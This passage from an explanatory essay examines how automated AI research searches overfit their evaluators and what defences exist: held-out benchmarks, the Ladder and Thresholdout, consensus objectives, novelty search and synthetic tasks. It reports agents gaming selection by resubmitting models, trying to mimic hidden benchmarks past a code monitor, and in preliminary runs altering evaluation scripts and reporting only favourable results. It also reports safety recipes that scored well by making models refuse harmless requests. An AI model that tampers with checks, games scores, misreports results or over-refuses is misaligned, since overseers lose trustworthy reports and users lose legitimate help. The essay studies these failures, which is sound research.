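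The difference between results on searched and held-out benchmarks is clearest where the agents searched on only one benchmark. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a longer version of the work on Anthropic's blog, describes a team that searched on a single test of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the data a model reads. The winning recipe closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so the model got worse on the second. Three more teams each searched on a different test of jailbreaks, prompts worded to get around a model's safety training. On the tests a team had not used, its winning recipe's average change in score was within 0.03 of zero, on a scale from 0 to 1. The success on held-out benchmarks in the main experiment therefore seems to depend on searching on several different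 tests at once.

The capability results are less reassuring. The evaluator disqualifies a recipe only if the trained model's 95% interval lies entirely below the original model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a score must drop by more than roughly 11 to 13 points to disqualify a recipe. All ten reported recipes passed, even though every one lowered the score on IFEval, the test of following instructions, and five lowered it by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. A paired comparison would be stricter and require no further testing. If the two models gave different results on a fifth of the 200 prompts, a drop of about 6 points would equal two standard errors.

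Chen and colleagues took the leaders of their search and selected for further testing whichever recipes scored highest on a held-out benchmark. Because that benchmark had helped to choose the recipes, they called it a validation set and used Petri, an automated audit, as the final test. In Petri, one language model invents situations that might provoke a given fault, and a judge rates the worst behavior from 1 to 10. The chosen recipes did better than the untrained models on almost every fault. They also kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger, but that comparison used the validation benchmark, so it is better evidence that the gains hold on larger models than that they hold on new questions.

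The audits also suggest that the later part of the search achieved little. For deception, the untrained model's Petri score was 7.5, where lower is better. A recipe from the middle of the leaderboard lowered it to 5.4, and the winning recipe lowered it to 5.7. For prompt injection, the middle recipe lowered the score from 8.7 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. Only four recipes were audited for each of the two faults, which is too few to tell whether the recipes had stopped improving or were still improving slowly.

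One of the main results had no such check. The agents' best recipes beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on all seven faults the humans worked on, but they were compared on the hill-climbing score. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 recipes, while the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Chen and colleagues mention both points and don't treat the comparison as a direct contest.

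Some agents worked out how to exploit selection inflation. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 recipes for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the flagged recipes, a resubmission, reached the top three on its leaderboard. Scoring models again on a fresh confirmation set removes the advantage of a lucky score.

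### Giving the search less feedback

A team that can't afford a new confirmation set for every decision can reuse a hidden one if it reveals very little about the results. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed such a method for machine-learning competitions. It takes advantage of what the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle, that researchers care only whether a model improved on the previous best. The organizer chooses a step size η and keeps one published figure R, the best loss so far, where the loss is, for example, the share of wrong answers. For each new submission, the organizer:

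1. measures its loss on the hidden test;
2. if the loss is below R by more than η, rounds it to the nearest multiple of η and publishes it as the new R;
3. otherwise publishes the old R again.

With η = 0.01 and R = 0.20, a submission with a loss of 0.193 gets the reply 0.20, and R stays the same. A submission with a loss of 0.186 gets the reply 0.19, which becomes the new R.

Since the loss can't fall below zero and each update lowers R by about η or more, R can change only about 1/η times. All that the participants learn is when those changes happened and what the new values were. The number of bits therefore depends mainly on η and grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. The reasoning behind the leaked-bits theorem then limits the error to roughly

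η + √(1/(ηn))

for a test of n items, ignoring logarithms. A large step hides real improvements, and a small one reveals more about the test. The two terms balance when η is about n^(−1/3). Blum and Hardt prove that for k submissions, with high probability,

leaderboard error ≤ O( (log(kn) / n)^(1/3) )

The leaderboard error is the largest gap during the competition between R and the lowest true loss of any submission so far. If the organizer publishes every score at full precision, this error can grow like √(k/n).

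The guarantee is weak in absolute terms. For 10,000 questions and 1,000 submissions, the best choice of η in Blum and Hardt's inequality guarantees, with 95% probability, only that the error is below about 16 points. But this bound grows slowly, reaching only about 18 points after 100,000 submissions. The leaked-bits theorem would guarantee nothing after that many one-bit replies.

The method does better in practice than this suggests. Blum and Hardt give a version that doesn't require choosing a step size. It publishes a new score only if the improvement over the previous best exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. On a test with 4,000 labels, they attacked it by combining random answers that had happened to score well. Kaggle's usual scoring gave badly misleading results, but the Ladder's error stayed within the range expected from chance. They then replayed 1,785 real submissions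 to a Kaggle competition, and the ranking barely changed. That competition had shown little overfitting to begin with, so the replay shows that the method does no harm in such a case, but not that it corrects overfitting where it exists.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a reusable holdout called Thresholdout. Researchers can use the training data freely but can reach the hidden data only through an algorithm. For each candidate, the algorithm compares the results on the training data and the hidden data. If they are close, it confirms this and reveals nothing more. If they differ, it returns the hidden-data result with random noise added, a sign that the researchers have overfitted.

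The noise makes each answer nearly independent of any single hidden item, a property called differential privacy. The number of questions the algorithm can safely answer therefore grows exponentially with n, the size of the hidden set, as long as the researchers overfit no more than about n² times. An architecture search could use the search set in place of the training data if both sets came from the same source.

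Less feedback makes a search less efficient. With a step of one point, the Ladder does not report three separate improvements of 0.4 points, although together they would be large enough to report. Withholding which questions failed also leaves the search with less to guide its next proposal. The evidence suggests this loss is sometimes small. Patel and Patel gave their first campaign a detailed diagnosis of each candidate, but the diagnosis made no measurable difference to what transferred. In the Anthropic system, the best sycophancy score fell from 23.3% to 17.1% of the gap when the five agents could not see one another's results, but Chen and colleagues regard this as suggestive at most because each condition had only one run. Messages about crashes or malformed code are a good compromise, because they help the search a great deal and usually reveal little about the hidden questions.

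### Hidden conditions that the search cannot guess

Limiting feedback is no help if the search can work out the hidden test in advance. Gallego, whose kernels often failed on one new configuration, draws six rules from those experiments:

1. Check the task description for leaks like the three in his own cryptographic tasks.
2. Assume that the search will guess any condition from a short public list.
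3. Don't rely on written prohibitions, because a program can obey the wording and still specialize for the test.
4. Know what code inspection misses. A simple text search finds branches on particular settings, but it won't find code that runs out of fast memory, or a constant that is wrong by 5 in about 8.6 billion.
5. Measure performance as well as correctness on the held-out condition.
6. Give the cause of each failure along with the failure rate, since some failures come from hardware limits.

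The first two rules belong together because removing a leak protects a test only if the search can't predict the answer without it, and models have learned the common standards. Gallego's held-out grid sizes exposed specialized kernels because the models had optimized for powers of two, and sizes such as 192 and 1,536 are not powers of two. Someone testing a language-model architecture could similarly use texts of 3,000 tokens instead of 4,096, or documents written after the search ended.

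By this standard, Anthropic's held-out benchmarks have a weakness, because an agent could make a fair guess at which one was hidden. Most are well-known public tests, and the agents begin by surveying the literature on each fault, including its benchmarks. The protection is a second model that reads each recipe's code and rejects any use of benchmark data. That should stop copying, but it is less certain to stop an agent from inventing exercises in a familiar benchmark's style. In ten of the 39 flagged recipes, the agent had tried something like this.

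The fifth rule matters because a specialized program can still be correct. Of the nine kernels tuned only for the measured settings, eight gave the right answers on the held-out configuration but ran slower than the original, so a correctness check alone would have passed them. If designers advertise an architecture as faster or more accurate, the held-out test likewise has to measure speed or accuracy, not just confirm that the model trains without errors.

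### Blind spots that both tests share

A held-out test can have entirely new questions and still reward the same wrong behavior as the search benchmark. HarmBench and StrongREJECT, two of the benchmarks in the jailbreak experiments, both measure whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a model that refuses every request will do very well on both.

Chen and colleagues expected this and also rejected recipes that made the model turn down harmless requests. The rejected recipes had much better search scores than the accepted ones, closing 80.1% of the gap on HarmBench (against 28.6%) and 95.2% on StrongREJECT (against 43.1%). Some left the model answering only 6% of harmless requests. Without the extra check, a team that searched on HarmBench and confirmed on StrongREJECT could easily have chosen a nearly useless model and seen a large gain on both tests.

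The pattern appeared again when agents worked on ten kinds of unsafe behavior at once in a model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring submission got 48.0, but the evaluator rejected it for refusing too much. The best submission that passed every check got 21.6. Of the 73 rejections in that run, 69 involved excessive refusal.

Held-out tests also differ in how much they share with the search. Anthropic's held-out test for power seeking used other games from the same benchmark, scored the same way. For prompt injection, the search used text tasks and the held-out test used an agent with software tools. The prompt injection result is stronger evidence, because a flaw in the power-seeking benchmark's scoring would affect both the search and the held-out games.

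A team can reduce this risk by choosing held-out tests with a different format and scoring method, and by including at least one test on which the obvious shortcut would lower the score. The check on harmless requests was such a test, but the researchers included it only because they already knew that refusing more is the easiest way to look safe.

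## Searching without one fixed evaluator

Extra checks like the one on harmless requests catch only the shortcuts that researchers foresee. A long search may find others, so some researchers try not to depend on one fixed evaluator. They choose candidates by a vote across many objectives, reward candidates for being different, measure abilities more basic than those a benchmark tests, or keep changing the tests.

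### Letting many objectives vote

*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra, 2026) uses language models to write the scoring rules as well as the solutions. The goal is to find faster ways to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Each problem has a set of yes/no variables and a long list of conditions that involve three variables each, and the solver has to find values that satisfy every condition. A solver that is fast with 100 variables may be far too slow with 1,000, and testing on large problems takes a lot of computation. The scoring rules therefore have to estimate how a solver will do on large problems from its results on fairly small ones.

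One agent writes objectives, which are short programs that turn a solver's test results into a score. The project ended with 42 of them, including one that a human expert wrote at the start. The system combines them in four steps:

1. It ranks the n designs under each objective, from 0 for the best to n − 1 for the worst.
2. It computes Kendall's rank correlation between every pair of objectives.
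3. It weights each objective by its median correlation with the others (or zero, if that is negative), multiplied by 0.9 for every round since its creation.
4. It scales the weights to add up to one and averages each design's ranks:

consensus score = Σᵢ wᵢ · Rᵢ / (n − 1)

Here wᵢ is the weight of objective i and Rᵢ is the design's rank under it, so lower is better. Suppose four objectives rank four designs:

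| Objective | Ranking, best first | Median correlation with the others | Age in rounds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, D | 0.67 | 2 | 0.46 |
| 2 | A, C, B, D | 0.33 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 | B, A, C, D | 0.33 | 0 | 0.28 |
| 4 | D, C, B, A | −0.67 | 0 | 0 |

Design A has a consensus score of 0.09, B 0.32, C 0.58 and D 1. Objective 4 has no influence because its ranking conflicts with the others.

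Voting by rank limits the damage from a bug. If one objective gives a worthless design an extremely good score, the design's consensus score improves by no more than about that objective's weight. In an average of raw scores, the same bug could decide the whole ranking.

But the method assumes the majority is right. If objectives 1 to 3 all measure speed on small problems and objective 4 measures speed on large ones, D is the solver the researchers want, but it ranks last. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their weighting can't distinguish an informative majority from objectives that merely echo one another. In their own portfolio, a group of 23 objectives linked by correlations of at least 0.7 held 74% of the weight. A supervising agent, which reviews the objectives and can adjust their weights, raised the group's share to 90%. Shared mistakes are more likely because all the agents ran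 on the same language model, GPT-5.2.

A short calculation shows how much shared errors matter. If each of K equally weighted objectives has an error with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, their average has an error of

σ · √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/K)

With independent errors (ρ = 0), 42 objectives would reduce the error by 85%. With ρ = 0.5, they would reduce it by 28% and four objectives would reduce it by 21%, so adding more objectives of the same kind soon adds little.

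### The results on 3-SAT

To find out what voting contributes, Zhang and colleagues repeated the search with different objectives. For each search, they measured the largest problem size at which its designs solved more than half of 100 test problems within the step limit. All the searches started from the same solver, which reached 453 variables on this measure.

| Objective that guided the search | Largest size after 56 new designs | Largest size at the end |
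|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 905 | 1,280 |
| Consensus without the supervising agent | 905 | 905 |
| Expert's objective, fixed, first run | 1,280 | 2,560 |
| Expert's objective, fixed, second run | 640 | 640 |
| Objective written by a language model, fixed | 905 | 905 |
| Share of problems solved at size 320, fixed | 453 | 453 |
| Average of logarithms, fixed, two runs | 453 | 453 |

The searches in the first four rows each made 166 new designs and the others each made about 60, so the middle column is the fairer comparison.

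A bad fixed objective can stop a search. One of the objectives that never got past 453 gave no further reward once a solver could handle 320 variables. However, the researchers picked these objectives because they expected them to fail, so the results don't show how often an ordinary fixed objective would fail.

The evidence that voting beats a good fixed objective is much weaker. Of the two runs with the expert's objective, one did better than the single consensus run and one did worse. The expert's objective also led to the fastest solver in the study. Three runs are too few to show which method is better on average or more reliable. The original, longer campaign with consensus reached 1,810 variables, but it combined designs from several earlier searches.

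The best argument for consensus is design 247. The expert's objective fits curves to a solver's step counts on small problems and extrapolates them to 2,000 variables. Design 247's step counts fit one of these curves almost perfectly, so this objective ranked it second of 414 designs, although nobody had tested it on more than 320 variables. Consensus ranked it 172nd because many of the later objectives reward performance on large problems. Design 247 might still be good, but a search guided by the extrapolation is rewarded for producing designs with smooth curves on small problems, however they perform on large ones.

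### Rewarding difference

Novelty search leaves the score out altogether. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley presented the case for it in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). The experimenter chooses a way to describe behavior, and the search favors candidates that behave unlike the others:

novelty(x) = (1/k) · Σᵢ distance(x, neighborᵢ)

The sum covers the k candidates, past or present, whose behavior is closest to that of x.

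Lehman and Stanley compared two search methods on simulated robots in a maze. The first rewarded robots for ending up near the exit, which kept steering them into dead ends beside it, and it solved the harder maze in 3 of 40 runs. The second rewarded robots only for ending up somewhere new, and it solved the same maze in 39 of 40. But after they opened the outer wall, so that a robot could always find somewhere new by wandering off, both methods nearly always failed.

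A search for novelty can exploit its measure of novelty, even though it can't exploit a benchmark it never uses. Suppose we define a model's behavior as its answers to 1,000 questions. A network that answers at random differs from every competent network and from other random ones, so the search will collect such networks. The Noise operation that DARTS wrongly chose would score very well on this measure.

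Quality-diversity methods use the score again, but only to compare similar designs. MAP-Elites, the best known of them, sorts designs into cells by features such as size and depth, and a new design replaces the one in its cell only if it scores higher. This would help with an error like the one in DARTS, where the evaluator overrated skip connections. If the cells sorted networks by their number of skip connections, the search would keep the best-scoring network it found for each number. Training each of these in full would expose the error, whereas a search that kept only its top scorers might have no good network left to train.

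Adding finalists for variety increases selection inflation only slightly. On a confirmation set of 10,000 questions, going from five finalists to twenty raises the limit on this inflation for a fixed list by about 0.3 points. The features used to define the cells must still be relevant to the bias being addressed. Cells based on depth, for example, would not counter a bias towards skip connections if networks of every depth had room for them.

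The evidence from architecture search is thin. LLMatic (2024) combines a language model with quality-diversity search. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists LLMatic's average test accuracy on CIFAR-100 as 71.6% after it tried 2,000 architectures, compared with 71.8% for ordinary evolution and 71.0% for random search after 500 each. The methods didn't all choose from the same designs, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that quality-diversity search helped to find a more accurate network.

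Yoshimura and colleagues use diversity differently in their own system, LLMasTool. They noticed that language models tend to propose familiar designs, so an ordinary algorithm picks the kind of change and suggests where to make it, drawing on more than 1,400 components taken from existing code. The language model only fills in the details. Some prompts tell it to avoid the choices it would usually make, and others leave it very little to decide.

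In searches of 100 architectures, each trained for a single pass over a set of images, the best network reached 33.5% accuracy when the language model planned the changes itself. Spreading the changes over many directions raised this by 2.7 points, to 36.2%. Making better use of the accuracy scores, by favoring kinds of change that had raised accuracy before, added another 4.6 points, bringing it to 40.8%.

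LLMasTool thus changes which candidates the evaluator scores, but not the evaluator itself. In a longer search on CIFAR-100, keeping the evaluator fixed did no visible harm. The best of 500 architectures beat the starting network by 7.1 points on the validation images and 7.0 points on the test images.

### Loss on new text

Another approach keeps a single score but makes it as general as possible. For language models, the obvious choice is prediction loss on text that people wrote after the search began. Candidates cannot have been trained on this text, and earlier scores on it cannot have influenced which candidates the search proposed. Researchers would need to score a baseline on the same documents, because one month's text may be harder to predict than another's. They would also need new documents each time they feed a result back into the search.

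New text prevents memorization and adaptive reuse, but the loss is still an average over all words, most of which are easy. Suppose one word in a hundred depends on a fact from much earlier in the document. A design that gives the right word a 2% higher probability than another design does in the other 99 cases can give it one-seventh the probability in that one case and still have the same loss.

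Something like this happens in real models. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 language models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on at least a trillion tokens each. Some were Transformers, and the others were linear models with a compressed memory, like the designs in ASI-Arch. One of his tests gives the birth years of five people in five plain sentences, scatters these through unrelated Wikipedia text and asks for one of the years. The following results are for models with 8 billion parameters:

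| Model | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | Average of 13 standard benchmarks | Birth years recalled across 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | 9.60 | 66.9% | over 97% |
| Best linear model on the benchmarks | 9.20 | 68.2% | at most 68.2% |

A search that used either perplexity or the benchmark average would choose the linear model, but the Transformer is the better choice for answering questions about a document.

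The Wikipedia text in this comparison was not new, but newer text would not fix a weak memory. Patel, Reddy and colleagues also found that loss predicts benchmark results poorly, as did Liquid AI. However, ASI-Arch's results suggest that a small model's loss helps predict a larger model's loss.

### Synthetic tasks for basic abilities

Poli, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures*, test designs on small artificial tasks instead of ordinary text. Their method, mechanistic architecture design or MAD, has six:

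- *Recall:* the model reads pairs of symbols and has to give the partner of a symbol it has seen.
- *Fuzzy recall:* the same, but each item in a pair may span several symbols.
- *Noisy recall:* the same as plain recall, with irrelevant symbols in between.
- *Selective copying:* the model repeats the relevant symbols in order and ignores the rest.
- *Compression:* the model packs a sequence into a single token from which another part of the network can rebuild it.
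- *Memorization:* the model learns a fixed table of pairs during training.

Each test trains a network of only two blocks, which takes minutes. Poli and colleagues tested 21 architectures this way, tuning the training settings for each one and giving all those with a fixed-size memory the same amount of memory. They also trained more than 500 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters to find the lowest perplexity different architectures could reach with a given amount of computation.

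The clearest result concerns Hyena, an architecture based on long convolutions. Poli and colleagues used MAD to choose a series of improvements to it, and versions with higher MAD scores also had lower perplexity at scale. This is better evidence than a correlation among existing designs, because MAD scores still tracked perplexity after the researchers had used them to select changes. But the result covers one family of designs and a handful of changes, far fewer than an automated search would try.

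The correlation was noisier between families. Scores on the memorization task had no visible relation to perplexity, perhaps because all the designs did about equally well on it. The architectures also ranked differently when they read single bytes instead of word fragments, so a single set of synthetic scores can't predict both rankings. On bytes, the standard Transformer fell behind even the simpler alternatives.

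A more basic problem is that Poli and colleagues judged the MAD tasks by how well they predict perplexity. A search on MAD scores could therefore find designs that have excellent perplexity but still fail to recall a birth year.

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, considers recall and copying too easy to separate good architectures from bad ones. The five tasks in that paper require a model to follow a chain of links, to list everything an item depends on, to store facts from invented biographies, to do arithmetic without writing down the steps, and to learn a nested grammar. Models with fewer than 100 million parameters can learn them. These tasks led to Canon layers, which mix each token's internal values with those of the three tokens before it. The 64 large models were mainly a test of whether the lessons from the small ones would hold:

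| Finding from small models on synthetic tasks | Result with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| Canon layers improve Transformers | Confirmed: the benchmark average rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points in all four settings |
| With Canon layers, the simplest linear model matches a more elaborate one | Mostly confirmed: within 0.3 points on the average, but 1 point behind on MMLU at the largest size |
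| Canon layers never make linear models worse | Contradicted: one 1.3-billion-parameter model lost 2.3 points on MMLU |
| Transformers can reason through more steps than linear models | Mostly untestable: nearly all the models were close to guessing on questions with two steps |

The success with Canon layers is impressive because it did not show up clearly in ordinary pretraining at a smaller scale. With 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gains were generally smaller than the differences between random seeds. Allen-Zhu estimates that a run on the synthetic tasks costs 100 to 1,000 times less than one of the large runs.

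The evidence has limits. One researcher designed the tasks, the layers and the large test, though he tuned the baselines carefully. His standard 8-billion-parameter Transformer scored 2.5 points higher than one Nvidia had trained on the same data with the same budget. The large linear models also used improved versions of the original designs. And an automated search needs to rank hundreds of candidates, but a few correct predictions about design choices don't show how well synthetic scores would do that.

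MAD is itself becoming a benchmark. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) compares new designs on three of its tasks. *Free Energy Mixer* (2026) calls MAD a "reliable predictor of large-scale behavior" and cites its validation on more than 500 language models. Those models cover at most 21 architectures, trained at different sizes and for different lengths, so the evidence is weaker than the number suggests.

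A search that writes code could exploit these tasks. Poli and colleagues mention that some architectures can have the solution to the recall task built in, without any training. An agent with information about the task could add a component that looks up matching symbols. The resulting model would get a perfect recall score but might be little use for ordinary language, where the relevant fact rarely appears in the same form as the question.

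### Tests that keep changing

A program that writes synthetic tasks can make new ones for every round, so a candidate can't fit itself to particular questions, but it can still fit itself to whatever the questions have in common. In the 3-SAT experiments, for example, the generator built each problem around a solution chosen in advance, which guarantees that the problem can be solved. On new problems from this generator with 2,560 variables, the winning solver needed a median of about 655,000 steps. A tuned version of the original solver had solved fewer than half of its problems after 25 million steps, so its median was more than 38 times as high.

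Zhang and colleagues then tried random problems without a built-in solution, using only those known to be solvable. On a hard set with 640 variables, the winner needed about 124,000 steps and the tuned original about 71,000. This comparison used only 52 problems, and the winner was faster again on an easier set. Still, the researchers could not have found the weakness with any number of new problems from the old generator.

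Some systems change the difficulty of the tests as the candidates improve. In POET, which researchers at Uber AI Labs introduced in 2019, simulated two-legged walkers learn to cross obstacle courses while the system alters the courses. POET keeps a new course only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and it prefers courses unlike the existing ones. It also tests each walker on other courses, because a skill learned on one may help on another. Some walkers crossed courses that the researchers could not solve by training a walker directly on them from the start.

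An architecture search could do the same with the number of links in a chain or the length of a text. Early on, when every design fails at four links, the test would use one or two, then add more as the designs improved. This would avoid the problem in Allen-Zhu's large models, where a two-step question could hardly distinguish designs because almost all of them scored near chance.

Scores from different rounds are hard to compare when the tests change. If candidates average 60% in round 1 and 75% in round 20, the designs may have improved or the tests may have become easier. Researchers can tell which by running some old candidates on the new tests and the new candidates on the old tests.

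Generated tests also need a check that is independent of the generator. A physics simulator can determine whether a walker has crossed a course, and a short program can check any proposed solution to a 3-SAT problem, although simulators can have bugs too, as ArchAgent's loophole showed. When a language model writes both the questions and the answers, there may be no such check. If its answers are wrong on 5% of the questions, a candidate that is always right scores 95%, while one that makes the same mistakes as the generator scores 100%. Writing new questions every round doesn't help, because the mistakes come from the generator.

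Giving agents control of the tests creates a more direct danger. In preliminary experiments with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues saw agents drift from the goal, alter the evaluation scripts and report only favorable results. The final system let the objectives change but kept the schedule of experiments fixed during a run and limited each agent's role.

### The criterion that remains

Any search needs a criterion for keeping some candidates and dropping others, and that criterion may be wrong. This objection applies to all these designs, and Zhang and colleagues accept part of it. They use a portfolio because, they argue, a higher-level objective for judging the objectives would only push the gaming problem "up one level". But the portfolio still relies on the rule that agreement is a sign of quality. The researchers also had to choose a measure of whether the portfolio worked, and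 they chose the largest problem size solved. Even Lehman and Stanley counted a run as a success only when a robot reached the exit.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't mean that every criterion is equally easy to exploit. Moving the criterion can help if the search then applies it less often. A novelty search that produces 10,000 designs without using a benchmark can't fit them to that benchmark. If the researchers then pick the best design on a test of 10,000 questions, there is no adaptive reuse, so the limit for a fixed list applies, which is 2.1 points of inflation on a 100-point scale. However, the search may never produce a good design, because nothing steers it towards one.

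Moving the criterion also helps when it makes the criterion easier for people to check. A reviewer can read a 50-line program that generates chains of links and confirm that its answers are right, which is much less work than checking 10,000 separate questions. Researchers would still have to test larger models to find out whether following such chains is a good sign of general ability.

Using several criteria to choose a design helps when they fail for different reasons. For a search that uses shared weights, a sensible set might include the usual validation loss, a short separate training run and a recall test. A design full of skip connections could do well on the first and would probably do badly on the other two. Three such measures may offer more protection than dozens of formulas that one language model has written from the same measurements. An agreement-weighted vote would be the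 wrong way to combine them, since it gives the least weight to whichever measure differs most from the rest. Requiring a minimum result on each one, as Chen and colleagues did when they rejected models that refused harmless requests, would keep a poor result on one measure from being outweighed by the others.
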